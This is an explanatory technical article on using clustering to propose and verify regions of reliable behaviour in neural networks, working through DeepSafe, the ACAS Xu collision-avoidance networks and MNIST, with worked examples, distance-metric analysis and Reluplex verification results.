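# Identifying regions of reliable behaviour in neural networks through clustering

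## What a region of reliable behaviour is, and why one looks for it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Nobody can predict its output for a new input by reading those numbers, and a network of any useful size has too many possible inputs to try them all. A region of reliable behaviour is a set of inputs for which someone has established, by proof or by measurement, that the output has a stated property, such as every input getting the same label. That finding does not apply to inputs outside the set.

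Clustering, which means grouping data points that lie close together, is one way to find sets worth checking. The idea goes back to Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, a preprint whose conference version, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2018), *DeepSafe*, followed a year later. In the same month as the conference version, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, a white paper, fitted the method into an argument about whole vehicles. The argument runs as a chain:

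1. Cluster the data to propose candidate regions.
2. Attach a conditional guarantee to each: if the input lies in this region, the output has this property.
3. Prove the guarantee, or measure how often it holds.
4. Use the guarantees, written as contracts between components, as premises in an argument about the system that contains the network.
5. Guard the rest: monitor for inputs outside every region, and take a fail-safe action when one turns up.

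*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) still uses this pattern. An analysis before deployment certifies part of a robot controller's input space, and a run-time shield monitors the rest and replaces unsafe actions there.

### Networks, labels and adversarial perturbations

A network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, layer i computes V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_i is the layer's list of values, W_i its weights and B_i its biases. Each entry of a layer is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until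 the outputs fit the examples.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses an example network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is their sum. For example, the input (0.5, 0.5) gives activations of 1 and 0 and an output of 1. When x₁ is no larger than x₂, the second neuron is off and the output equals x₁ + x₂. When x₁ is larger, both neurons are on and the output equals 2x₁. The network is therefore two linear functions joined along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Larger ReLU networks are also made of linear pieces, but have far more of them. Inside a small enough region, many neurons stay either on or off throughout, which makes the function there much easier to analyse.

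A classifier is a network that computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the best score. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a very slight change to a correctly classified input can often change its label. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and in images it may be too faint to see. Perturbations found on one network also tend to work on others, as Gopinath and colleagues point out, so an attacker does not need the target's weights.

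### ACAS Xu

Much of the evidence on regional guarantees comes from one system, ACAS Xu, which issues turning advice to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Five continuous inputs describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. There are five possible advisories: clear of conflict (do nothing), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of 45 networks runs. That network scores each advisory, and the lowest score wins. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the networks as a prototype replacement for a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, and reports that they take up less than 3 megabytes.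 The operational logic still relies on certified tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). The DeepSafe preprint gives the networks' size as 8 hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in each, while the white paper gives 6 hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. *Reluplex* supports the white paper's figures, because its "8 layers" include the input and output layers, leaving six hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

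### Why averages, single points and global rules fall short

The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy on a test set, the share of held-out examples it labels correctly. This average can hide a weakness concentrated in one kind of input. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the ACAS Xu networks with the lookup tables, state by state. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the table entry was clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70% of states where it called for a turn. If, hypothetically, nine states in ten were clear of conflict, the first of the five networks would agree with its table about 94% of the time overall, while disagreeing on more than four in ten of the states where the aircraft has to manoeuvre. Five networks is a small, arbitrarily chosen sample, and some of the disagreements may be as mild as a weak left in place of a strong left. Even so,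 the overall figure would be a poor guide to how the network behaves in any particular encounter.

A proof covers every input in a set, so it avoids the problem with averages. Such proofs commonly start from a single data point and show that every input within some distance δ of it gets the same label, a property called local robustness. Katz and colleagues tested this property at five arbitrary points of one ACAS Xu network. At three of them, the label stayed the same up to δ = 0.1, the largest distance tested. At the other two, the property held at 0.025 but failed at 0.05. One can therefore infer little about one point from the result at another, and the method provides no basis for choosing which points or distances to test. The sets are also small. If there are five inputs, each with a range of length one, a cube that extends 0.1 from its centre in every direction fills 0.2⁵ of the space,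 about one part in three thousand.

No useful classifier can be consistent everywhere, in the sense that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other share a label. On a path from an input labelled A to one labelled B, taken in steps shorter than ε, the label must change at some step, and the inputs on either side of that step break the rule. Only a network that assigns one label to everything satisfies it. A useful network's label should change somewhere, because at some distance "clear of conflict" should give way to a turn.

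There are ways to repair the global rule. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra label, in effect "abstain", for inputs close to a boundary. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies the rule only to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. Athavale and colleagues require agreement only when the network is highly confident about both nearby inputs. If a dog gets the label "dog" at 95% and a slightly altered copy gets "cat" at 60%, their rule allows it, provided the system rejects any answer below, say, 80%. Checking such a rule means reasoning about two runs of the network together, which takes a lot of computation. Earlier verifiers for this property could handle only about 15 ReLUs, while the 2026 method handles 500 in a wide network, or six layers of 50.

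That is real progress, and an ACAS Xu network has the same six layers of 50 neurons. But the confidence rule uses the network's own score to judge whether a boundary is far away, so a network that is confidently and uniformly wrong passes. Clustering uses labelled data instead. Where many examples with the same label lie close together, a boundary between them is unlikely.

### Proposing a region and checking it

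The standard clustering method is k-means. The user picks a number k and k starting centroids, and the algorithm then repeats two steps: assign each data point to the nearest centroid, then move each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it. It stops when the assignments no longer change. (DeepSafe applies it again inside any cluster with mixed labels, until each cluster has one label.)

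K-means can stop before the variance within the clusters is minimal, so the DeepSafe preprint is mistaken when it takes the end of the iterations as a sign that the minimum has been reached. Li, Metel and Takeda (2025), in *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees*, give an example with five points on a line, at −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5, and starting centroids at 0 and 2.5. The first three points go to the first centroid and the last two to the second, and the centroids move to −2 and 2. The point at 0 is now equally far from both, so the tie-breaking rule leaves it where it was, and the algorithm stops with a total squared distance of 8.5. Moving that point to the other cluster would have cut the total to about 5.2.

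Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* that with enough noise and enough dimensions, k-means almost always returns the partition it started from, even when other methods recover the clusters easily. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to grow roughly as the cube of the number of points. The ACAS Xu data, with five dimensions and over 2.6 million points, have far too few dimensions for this, as do 60,000 images of 784 pixels. The failure is more of a concern when clustering a few hundred long activation vectors.

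A cluster is only a candidate region that a solver must then check, so a poor cluster mostly just wastes time. For a region whose expected label is l, the solver searches the region for an input that scores at least as high on some other label as on l. It may find such an input, which is a counterexample. It may prove that none exists, which makes the candidate a verified region. Or it may run out of time. A solver is sound if its answers are correct, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

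A method can be sound without being complete, as the small network above shows. The network's output never exceeds 2. Athavale and colleagues describe a faster method that encloses the possible values in a simple geometric shape, which gives a range of 0 to 3. This range is sound because it contains the true one, but it is too wide to confirm that the output stays below 2.5. Reluplex, the solver behind DeepSafe, is sound and complete in theory, but it can be slow. Katz and colleagues proved the underlying problem NP-complete, so no known method is quick on every case. Their original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and a few never finished. These checks have since become a standard benchmark, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) gave solvers 116 seconds for each of 186 instances.

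That holds on paper, but Reluplex computes with rounded numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding error do not amount to a guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the arithmetic on the machine that runs them, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. These networks were designed to mislead verifiers, so the result probably matters most to a buyer with reason to distrust the supplier.

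One guarantee in the white paper concerns the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) in the space of the five scaled ACAS Xu inputs. The advisory is clear of conflict for every input within 0.28 of that point, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the five coordinates. If each scaled input again runs over an interval of length one, this region fills at most about one part in two thousand of the space, so a verified cluster is not much bigger than the cube around a single point. Clustering gives a reason to look there and to stop at that radius, but covering much of the space would take a great many such regions.

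### Consistent, correct and safe

Gopinath and colleagues call a region "safe" when the solver finds no counterexample in it. This term makes it easy to confuse three different properties.

A network's output is consistent over a region if the network gives every point in the region the same label. A solver can prove consistency because it depends only on the network.

An output is correct if it is the label the input ought to have. The proof of correctness depends on an assumption, which DeepSafe states as a hypothesis, that every input within the cluster's radius has the same true label as the examples in the cluster. No solver can check this, since the true label is not part of the network. The preprint explains that if the training data are unrepresentative, the cluster and the network may both give the whole region a label that is wrong for part of it. For ACAS Xu, one can at least check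 labels against the lookup table at its grid points, but no such table exists for photographs of a street.

Safety depends on what the output does to the system, not only on whether the output is correct. Mistaking a green light for yellow is a tolerable error for a car, but mistaking red for green could kill someone. This is the reason for targeted robustness, which guarantees that no input in a region gets one particular wrong label. A network can also satisfy every requirement on its individual outputs and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because each advisory changes the situation in which the next one is issued.

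Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the networks in this closed loop under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Their search usually took less than a minute to find a case in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the two still collided. The advisory came too late, though it is hard to call it wrong. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in. Bak and Tran did prove the system safe when they limited the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. With the original unrounded networks, they found another collision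 at 964 feet per second.

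## Grouping labelled inputs into candidate regions

DeepSafe builds its candidate regions from every input with a known label, which includes the validation and test sets as well as the training data. Its clustering step is a modified k-means that Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, a piece of guidance for engineers, call "Label Guided K-Means". It works as follows:

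1. Set k to the number of distinct labels in the data.
2. Run k-means.
3. Look at the labels in each cluster. If they all agree, the cluster is pure and needs no more work.
4. If they differ, run k-means again on that cluster alone, with k equal to the number of distinct labels in it.
5. Repeat until every cluster is pure.

Each run is ordinary k-means, which is unsupervised, so it groups the points by position and ignores their labels. The labels matter only between runs, when they determine which clusters to split, into how many parts, and when to stop. The first run therefore does not usually give one cluster per label. In the DeepSafe preprint's toy example of stars and circles on a plane, two labels end up as five clusters.

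The loop nearly always ends, because a cluster of one point is pure. It fails to end only when identical inputs have different labels, since no clustering can separate them. Mislabelled examples are probably a more common problem, since a single one forces the cluster around it to break up. Granular-ball computing, a family of methods that summarise data as labelled balls, can tolerate some of these errors. *An Efficient and Adaptive Granular-ball Generation Method in Classification Problem* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes almost the same loop, except that splitting stops once the share of a group's points with its majority label reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 90%, one wrong label in twenty would not cause a split. This tolerance suits a classifier better than it suits DeepSafe, which tries to prove that only one label occurs in a region. Seeking that proof makes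 little sense when the region already contains examples of two labels.

### An example on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. Examples with label A lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and examples with label B lie at 7 and 8. There are two labels, so k = 2, and k-means separates {0, 1, 2} from {7, 8, 10}. The first cluster is pure, but the second contains both labels, so k-means runs on it again with k = 2. If the centroids start at 7 and 10, this splits it into {7, 8} and {10}. All three clusters are now pure, so the loop ends.

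| Points | Label | Centroid | Largest distance, R | Average distance, r | Density, n/r | Region within r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | A | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 1/3 to 5/3 |
| 7, 8 | B | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 7 to 8 |
| 10 | A | 10 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 10 only |

Different starting points can produce different clusters. If the second run starts from 7 and 8, the point at 10 joins the one at 8, the centroids move to 7 and 9, and the point at 8 is now equally far from both. If it stays with 10, the cluster {8, 10} is mixed, and one more split puts 7, 8 and 10 in separate clusters. Xia and colleagues start from one randomly chosen point of each label, which avoids the problem here because both possible starts, 7 and 10 or 8 and 10, put the two B points, 7 and 8, together.

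The table gives two distances because DeepSafe replaces R, the distance from the centroid to the farthest point in the cluster, with r, the average distance of the points from the centroid. Gopinath and colleagues use r as the radius because the edges of a cluster tend to lie where data are sparse and the label may change. For the cluster at 0, 1 and 2, the region runs from 1/3 to 5/3 and leaves out two of the three examples. At least one example is nearly always left out, because the average distance is smaller than the maximum unless all the points are equally far from the centroid, as 7 and 8 are.

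Xie, Zhang and Xia (2025), in *Approximate Borderline Sampling using Granular-Ball for Classification Tasks*, count this as a defect of granular balls, which use the same centre and radius. *GBSVM* (2022) describes a trade-off in which the average distance gives a clearer boundary between labels, while the largest distance covers all the points. The smaller radius seems better for a guarantee, since a claim about a smaller region is more likely to be true, but even a small cut in radius can exclude most of the ball's volume. Cutting the radius by a third removes 87% of the volume in five dimensions, and cutting it by 1% removes more than 99.9% in 784 dimensions.

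Grese and Pasareanu keep the centroid but use a solver to set the radius. The solver finds how far from the centroid the network's label stays the same, which gives a "verified radius". In the example, a network that switched from A to B at 4.5 could have a verified radius of almost 3.5 around the centroid at 1. The region would then reach nearly to 4.5, although there are no examples between 2 and 7. The network would give the same label throughout the region, but the data give little reason to think that label is correct much beyond 2.

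DeepSafe ranks its clusters by density, n/r, and sets aside the sparse ones, assuming that a network should be well trained where examples are close together. However, n/r measures points per unit of distance rather than volume, which favours large clusters. If one cluster has 1,000 points with an average distance of 0.5, and another has 50 points with an average distance of 0.05, their densities are 2,000 and 1,000, so the first ranks higher. In five dimensions, though, the second has 5,000 times as many points for its volume, so the ranking can put the wrong cluster first if a region's reliability depends on how closely its examples are packed.

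### The same-label hypothesis

The hypothesis on which DeepSafe's claims of correctness depend can now take an exact form. For a cluster with centroid c, average distance r and label l,

‖x − c‖ ≤ r ⇒ the true label of x is l,

where ‖x − c‖ is the distance from x to c. Gopinath and colleagues defend this with a comparison. A network concentrates on certain features of its input, which helps it to generalise but, they argue, tends to make it inaccurate very close to known examples. Clustering would make a poor classifier overall, but very close to known examples they are willing to treat it as an oracle.

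The hypothesis fails when a cluster's label is wrong for some input in its region. If the network labels that input correctly, the solver may return it as a counterexample, which a person then has to examine and reject. This wastes time but does no other harm. If the network makes the same mistake throughout the affected part of the region, the solver finds no counterexample there, so nobody is prompted to check the label.

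Overlapping clusters usually lead to the harmless kind of failure. K-means assigns each example to exactly one cluster, but the balls drawn around the clusters can still overlap. Gopinath and colleagues note that the right label is uncertain where balls with different labels meet. They say the smaller radius can exclude such areas, but it does not always do so. For example, the inputs labelled A could be at −8, 3.9, 4 and 4.1, and those labelled B at 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 17. Starting from 4 and 5, k-means splits the line at 4.5, and both clusters are pure at once. Their centroids are 1 and 8, and the smaller radius, the average distance to the centroid, is 4.5 for both. The A region therefore runs from −3.5 to 5.5 and contains three of the four B examples, so the labelled data already contradict the hypothesis.

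The stray points at −8 and 17 cause the problem. *Granular-Ball Fuzzy Set and Its Implementation in SVM* (2022) recommends the average distance because outliers do not easily affect it, but in a cluster of four points one outlier can affect it. Xie and colleagues say that overlap between granular balls tends to shrink as the balls become purer, but never disappears. In their method, a ball grows outwards from a chosen example and stops before it reaches an existing ball or an example with a different label. DeepSafe could get much of the benefit by checking each region for examples with the wrong label, which needs no solver.

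A related problem is that a ball fits a round cluster well, but a ball around a long, thin cluster also covers space at the sides, where there may be no examples or examples of something else. Lian, Xia and colleagues (2026) show this in *Adaptive k Nearest Neighbors Classifier via Granular Ball Computing* with crescent-shaped and ring-shaped data, where balls include points that do not belong and miss points that do. They conclude that purity is not enough to judge a ball by, because it does not measure how the points are arranged. They therefore first divide n points into about √n groups, so that each group has a simpler shape, and then make further splits based on both the labels and the spread of the points.

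Irrelevant attributes are harder to deal with. Suppose that one attribute, between 0 and 1, determines the label, and that 60 others are random numbers in the same range. On average the random attributes add 10 to the squared Euclidean distance between two inputs, while the relevant one adds at most 1. Two inputs with the same value of the relevant attribute are typically about 3.2 apart, and two with opposite extreme values are about 3.3 apart. The random attributes make distances vary by more than that difference, so the clusters mostly reflect noise. The DeepSafe preprint acknowledges the problem, and adds that a network learns to filter such attributes out. In this situation the network may well predict the true label better than the cluster does.

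Unrepresentative data can lead to the dangerous kind of failure. Suppose that in the first example the true label is B between 1.2 and 1.5, but nobody collected data there, so the A region includes that stretch. A network trained on the same data will probably output A there too. If it does, the proof will succeed even though A is the wrong label. The cluster is not an independent check on the network when both come from data with the same gap.

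For ACAS Xu the two are even less independent. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, experts listed important values for each of the five inputs, and the 2,662,704 labelled examples are all the combinations of those values. The labels came from running the network itself. The white paper mentions a check of these labels, but not what they were compared with. Any error the check missed would end up in a cluster, and the network's output would still match the cluster's label because the label came from the network. The check is important because such networks often differ from the lookup tables where a turn is due. The examples also form a grid, so their density reflects how closely the experts spaced the values, not how often aircraft meet in that way.

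One could partly test the hypothesis by leaving some labelled examples out of the clustering, then counting how many of those that fall in each region share its label. This would not reveal situations missing from all the labelled data. The preprint reports no such test, and its method uses the whole test set to form the clusters.

### Euclidean and Manhattan distance

Gopinath and colleagues clustered the ACAS Xu data by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two points' coordinates. For MNIST, they used Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and each of an image's 784 pixels is a dimension.

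They switched because of a 2001 result by Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim. *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* studies relative contrast, which is the difference between a point's distances to its farthest and nearest neighbours, divided by the distance to the nearest. If the nearest neighbour is 10 away and the farthest is 30 away, the contrast is 2. If they are 100 and 105 away, it is 0.05, and a small error in the data could change which point is nearest.

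With random, independent coordinates, contrast shrinks as dimensions are added. A Manhattan distance is a sum with one term for each of the d dimensions. The sum grows in proportion to d, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √d, because high and low terms partly cancel. The variation therefore becomes small compared with the distance itself, and all the points end up at nearly the same distance. Squaring the differences and taking a root does not change this. For two points with uniformly distributed coordinates, Aggarwal and colleagues proved that for large d the expected contrast is close to

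C · √(1/(2p + 1)) / √d,

where C is a constant, p is 1 for Manhattan distance and p is 2 for Euclidean.

By the formula, Manhattan distance gives higher contrast by a factor of √(5/3), or about 29%. Going from 5 dimensions to 784 divides the contrast by about 12.5 (a rough figure, since 5 is not large), so the choice of distance makes up for only a little of the loss. In simulations by Aggarwal and colleagues with ten random points, Manhattan distance had the higher contrast in 85% of trials in two dimensions and 98% in a hundred. Those percentages don't measure the size of the difference.

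Later work found that higher contrast makes little practical difference. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, confirmed that Manhattan distance has more contrast than Euclidean distance, and that the gap narrows as dimensions increase. They then classified points in 37 two-label problems from 25 databases by their 11 nearest neighbours. Accuracy did not differ significantly between Euclidean distance, Manhattan distance and a variant with p = 0.5. Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, proved that for broad classes of data with independent coordinates, distances bunch together exponentially fast as dimensions increase, at a rate that no choice of p can bring down to zero. They also identified distributions for which a small p does help. Still, the preprint's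 reason for preferring Manhattan distance on images looks weaker than it did in 2017.

The pixels of an image are far from independent, so MNIST is less difficult than data with 784 independent dimensions, though it is hard to say how much less. For one database with 5,000 attributes, Mirkes and colleagues calculated the effective number of dimensions using five methods and got results ranging from about 2 to 1,465.

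A more practical advantage of Manhattan distance is that Reluplex can handle it, because its formula is made of linear pieces, like a ReLU, while the Euclidean formula is not. For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues therefore computed r from Euclidean distances and then had the solver search the points within a Manhattan distance of r. The inequality given in the preprint to justify this is reversed, but the conclusion is correct. Manhattan distance is never smaller than Euclidean distance, so the searched set lies inside the Euclidean ball. In five dimensions, however, it fills only about a twentieth of the ball, so a proof leaves most of the original candidate region unchecked.

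### The clusters found

The preprint gives these counts for one ACAS Xu network and for MNIST. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled inputs | 2,662,704 | 60,000 |
| Dimensions | 5 | 784 |
| Labels | 5 | 10 |
| Clusters with more than one input | 7,100 | 4,524 |
| Single-input clusters | 146 | 3,029 |
| Average size of the larger clusters | 375 | 12.6 |
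| Share of inputs alone in a cluster | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 20 |

In both cases the loop produced far more clusters than there are labels. The ACAS Xu clusters are still well populated, with hundreds of examples in five dimensions. A typical MNIST cluster has only about 13 images, which can differ from one another in at most 12 independent directions, but the hypothesis covers all 784. The cluster provides no evidence about the other 772 or so, where one has to rely on the common-sense assumption that slightly changing some pixels does not turn one digit into another. That assumption is usually right, but it would apply just as well to a ball around a single image.

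A cluster with one input is useless as a candidate region because its radius is zero. Gopinath and colleagues suggest two explanations for a large number of these clusters. If data are sparse in the surrounding part of the space, the remedy is to collect more and retrain the network. If data are plentiful there, noise or redundant attributes are probably mixing the labels, so the loop keeps splitting. Sparsity has to be judged from the surroundings because n/r is undefined for a single point. Mislabelled examples and unlucky starting centroids can also isolate points, as the example on a line showed, and the cause cannot be determined from the counts alone.

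For MNIST, the problem probably comes from comparing raw pixels. Suppose a 1 is a vertical stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, where ink pixels have value 1 and blank pixels 0. If the stroke moves 3 pixels sideways, it no longer overlaps the original, and the Manhattan distance between the two images is 120. Adding a 30-pixel bar at the top of the original stroke turns it into a 7 at a distance of only 30, so the 1 is four times closer to this 7 than to the shifted 1.

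When noise is the problem, the preprint therefore suggests clustering at a higher layer of the network. Each input is then represented by a vector of activations, which usually has fewer entries than the input, and training tends to make those entries relevant to the label. If the network has learned to ignore the position of a stroke, the two 1s will lie close together, and clusters should be larger and need less splitting. Later methods also cluster activations and enclose the clusters in boxes.

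Clustering activations instead of pixels gives up some of the independence from the network that made clustering useful as a check. Gopinath and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method relies on the data and not on the network's parameters, but distances between activations depend on those parameters. If the labelled data contain no 7s in a certain handwriting, and the network maps such 7s to the same activations as 1s, they will fall deep inside a cluster of 1s and the network will label them as 1s. In pixel space, the same images might have been far from every cluster.

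## Proving that a network gives one answer throughout a region

Each cluster comes with a centroid c, a radius r and a label l. The same-label hypothesis concerns the true labels of the inputs around c, which no solver can know. A solver can settle the matching claim about the network, that it outputs l at every point of the region:

‖x − c‖ ≤ r ⇒ score(x, l) > score(x, l′) for every other label l′.

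There are too many points to try one by one, so the solver searches for a violation instead. For one wrong label l′, the query is whether there is an input x such that

‖x − c‖ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l).

If the solver proves that no input meets both conditions, l outscores l′ throughout the region. A tie counts as a violation, which is the cautious choice. For ACAS Xu, the comparison is reversed because the lowest score wins.

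Gopinath and colleagues could put this query to Reluplex because the network's layers, the Manhattan distance and the comparison of two scores are all made of linear pieces. Many classifiers end with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and is not made of linear pieces. Leaving it out does not change the comparison, because softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

### One query for each wrong label

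An ACAS Xu cluster needs four queries and an MNIST cluster needs nine. If the solver proves all of them, the candidate becomes a verified region. If it proves only some, the result is targeted robustness. For example, the solver might prove that no input in the region gets "strong left" and then run out of time on "weak left".

The query is slightly stricter than targeted robustness requires. Suppose that at some input the right label l scores 2, l′ scores 3 and a third label scores 5. This input is a counterexample to the query for l′ because l′ outscores l, but the network outputs the third label. A proof that no counterexample exists therefore establishes targeted robustness against l′, but, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge, a counterexample need not be an input that gets the label l′, so it may not refute targeted robustness. Requiring l′ to score at least as well as every other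 label would make the query exact. For ACAS Xu this adds only three linear conditions, and it might establish some targeted guarantees that the simpler query misses.

The order of the queries matters because Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists. Gopinath and colleagues start with the label that scores second-highest at the centroid and work down. If the right label scores 9 there and two wrong ones score 7 and 1, the one scoring 7 is more likely to overtake the right label somewhere in the region because its score is closer. One counterexample is enough to show that the region can't be fully verified. The queries don't depend on one another, so they can also run in parallel.

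### Why small regions are easier

A ReLU is either on or off, and a solver must consider both cases unless it can rule one out. With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network. Solvers avoid checking most of these, but undecided ReLUs are still the main source of difficulty. In a small region, many ReLUs cannot change state. If all but 20 are fixed, at most about a million combinations remain.

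The two-input network from the first section, for example, has hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and it outputs their sum. Within a Manhattan distance of 0.2 of the point (0.3, 0.7), x₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. Throughout this region, x₁ + x₂ is positive and x₁ − x₂ is never above zero, so the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. The network's output is therefore x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1.2 in the region. Because neither neuron switches, a solver can confirm that the output stays below 1.5 without considering separate on and off cases.

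Reluplex has a built-in step of this kind, called bound tightening. Gopinath and colleagues help this step by supplying the lowest and highest values of each input within the cluster, which Reluplex uses to calculate limits for the neurons.

### How much of an ACAS Xu cluster the solver searched

Reluplex used Manhattan distance to search the ACAS Xu clusters, although their radii are Euclidean. Two inputs that differ by 0.1 in each of five coordinates are 0.5 apart in Manhattan distance but about 0.22 apart in Euclidean distance. The searched region is therefore smaller than the cluster's region and lies inside it, so any counterexample found there also applies to the cluster.

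A proof, however, covers far less than the whole region. In five dimensions, the volumes are

- Manhattan: (2r)⁵ / 5! ≈ 0.27 r⁵
- Euclidean: (8π² / 15) r⁵ ≈ 5.26 r⁵

so the solver searched about 5% of the Euclidean ball. In two dimensions it would have been 64%. The searched set reaches the full radius only where a single input changes and the other four stay at the centroid's values. Where all five change equally, it stops at r/√5, which is 45% of the way.

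The set that Reluplex searched may also leave out most of the examples that formed the cluster. If these were spread evenly through a Euclidean ball, their average distance from the centre would be five-sixths of the ball's radius, and the searched set would contain about 2% of them, or seven or eight of the 375 examples in a cluster of average size. Real clusters are probably denser near the middle, so the true number may well be higher.

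Better options were available even with a solver limited to linear pieces. The largest cube that fits inside the Euclidean ball fills 11% of it, twice as much as the Manhattan region, and is defined by just a lower and an upper limit for each input. Another option is to search a Manhattan region of radius √5·r, which contains the entire Euclidean ball and has 2.8 times its volume. A proof there would cover the whole cluster, but the search would be harder and some counterexamples would fall outside the ball.

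The mismatch is dangerous if a later user overlooks it. Păsăreanu and colleagues correctly state their ACAS Xu contract in Manhattan distance, but elsewhere they describe a typical contract as covering all inputs within a given Euclidean distance of the centroid. If a run-time guard tested Euclidean distance against a radius proved for Manhattan distance, it would accept a region with 20 times the verified volume.

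### Results on ACAS Xu and MNIST

For the preprint, Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters of one ACAS Xu network, with a 12-hour limit per cluster.

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proof for all four wrong labels | 18 |
| Proof for some wrong labels, timeout on the rest | 9 |
| Timeout on every wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample | 6 |

These add up to 36, and the preprint does not account for the other four clusters. The labels came from the network itself, so its answers on the examples were already known. The 18 full proofs show that it also gives the same answer at every point between the examples within the Manhattan region.

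The rate of 18 out of 40 is a poor guide to the other 7,000 or so clusters. Gopinath and colleagues chose the densest clusters because they expected the network to behave well there, which should make the rate higher than it would be for the rest. But their measure of density also favours large clusters, which are harder to verify.

Păsăreanu and colleagues later reported proofs for 177 regions. The proofs ruled out every wrong label in 125 of these regions, and only particular wrong labels in the other 52. If these regions come from the same clustering, they make up about one cluster in 40. The white paper does not give the number of clusters tried, so there is no success rate to compare with the earlier one. The abstract of the conference version by Gopinath and colleagues mentions "many regions which were safe" but gives no count.

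The white paper's example contract guarantees the answer "clear of conflict" within a Manhattan distance of 0.28, so the sizes of the changes in the five inputs can total at most 0.28. One input can move by 0.28 if the others stay fixed, or all five can move by 0.056. If a scaled length of one stands for a full circle, the direction to the intruder could change by about 100 degrees on its own, or by about 20 degrees if the other inputs change by the same scaled amount. That is a useful range for a single encounter, but the region fills at most (2 × 0.28)⁵ / 5! ≈ 0.00046 of a space whose sides have length one. If all 177 regions were this large and none overlapped, they would cover about 8% of the space.

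The results for MNIST were much worse. Gopinath and colleagues tried the ten densest clusters, again with 12 hours for each, and none was fully safe. In eight of them, Reluplex found a counterexample for all nine wrong labels. In the two densest, it found counterexamples for every wrong label except the one that scored lowest at the centroid. The preprint does not say whether Reluplex proved these two cases or ran out of time, so at least 88 of the 90 queries failed. Gopinath and colleagues were not surprised, since MNIST networks were already known to be easy to fool.

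They converted the MNIST counterexamples into images to check them by eye, and show a 1 that the network mistakes for an 8, a 4 or a 3. This check is necessary because a Manhattan radius limits only the total change. An attacker or a solver can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels, and if the radius is large enough, this could add a real stroke and turn one digit into another.

### How experts judged the counterexamples

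Nobody can tell by looking whether a counterexample for ACAS Xu matters. Gopinath and colleagues asked the developers of the networks, who suggested that a counterexample should also have the same relative heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network gets right. They therefore used Reluplex to search the six failed clusters again with those three inputs fixed, so that only the distance and direction to the intruder could vary. They searched once with the values at the centroid and once with the combination that occurs most often in the cluster.

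These narrower searches found no counterexamples in two of the six clusters. Those two clusters are still not verified regions, because the original counterexamples exist even though they fail the developers' condition. In each of the other four, at least one search found a counterexample, which the experts accepted as valid.

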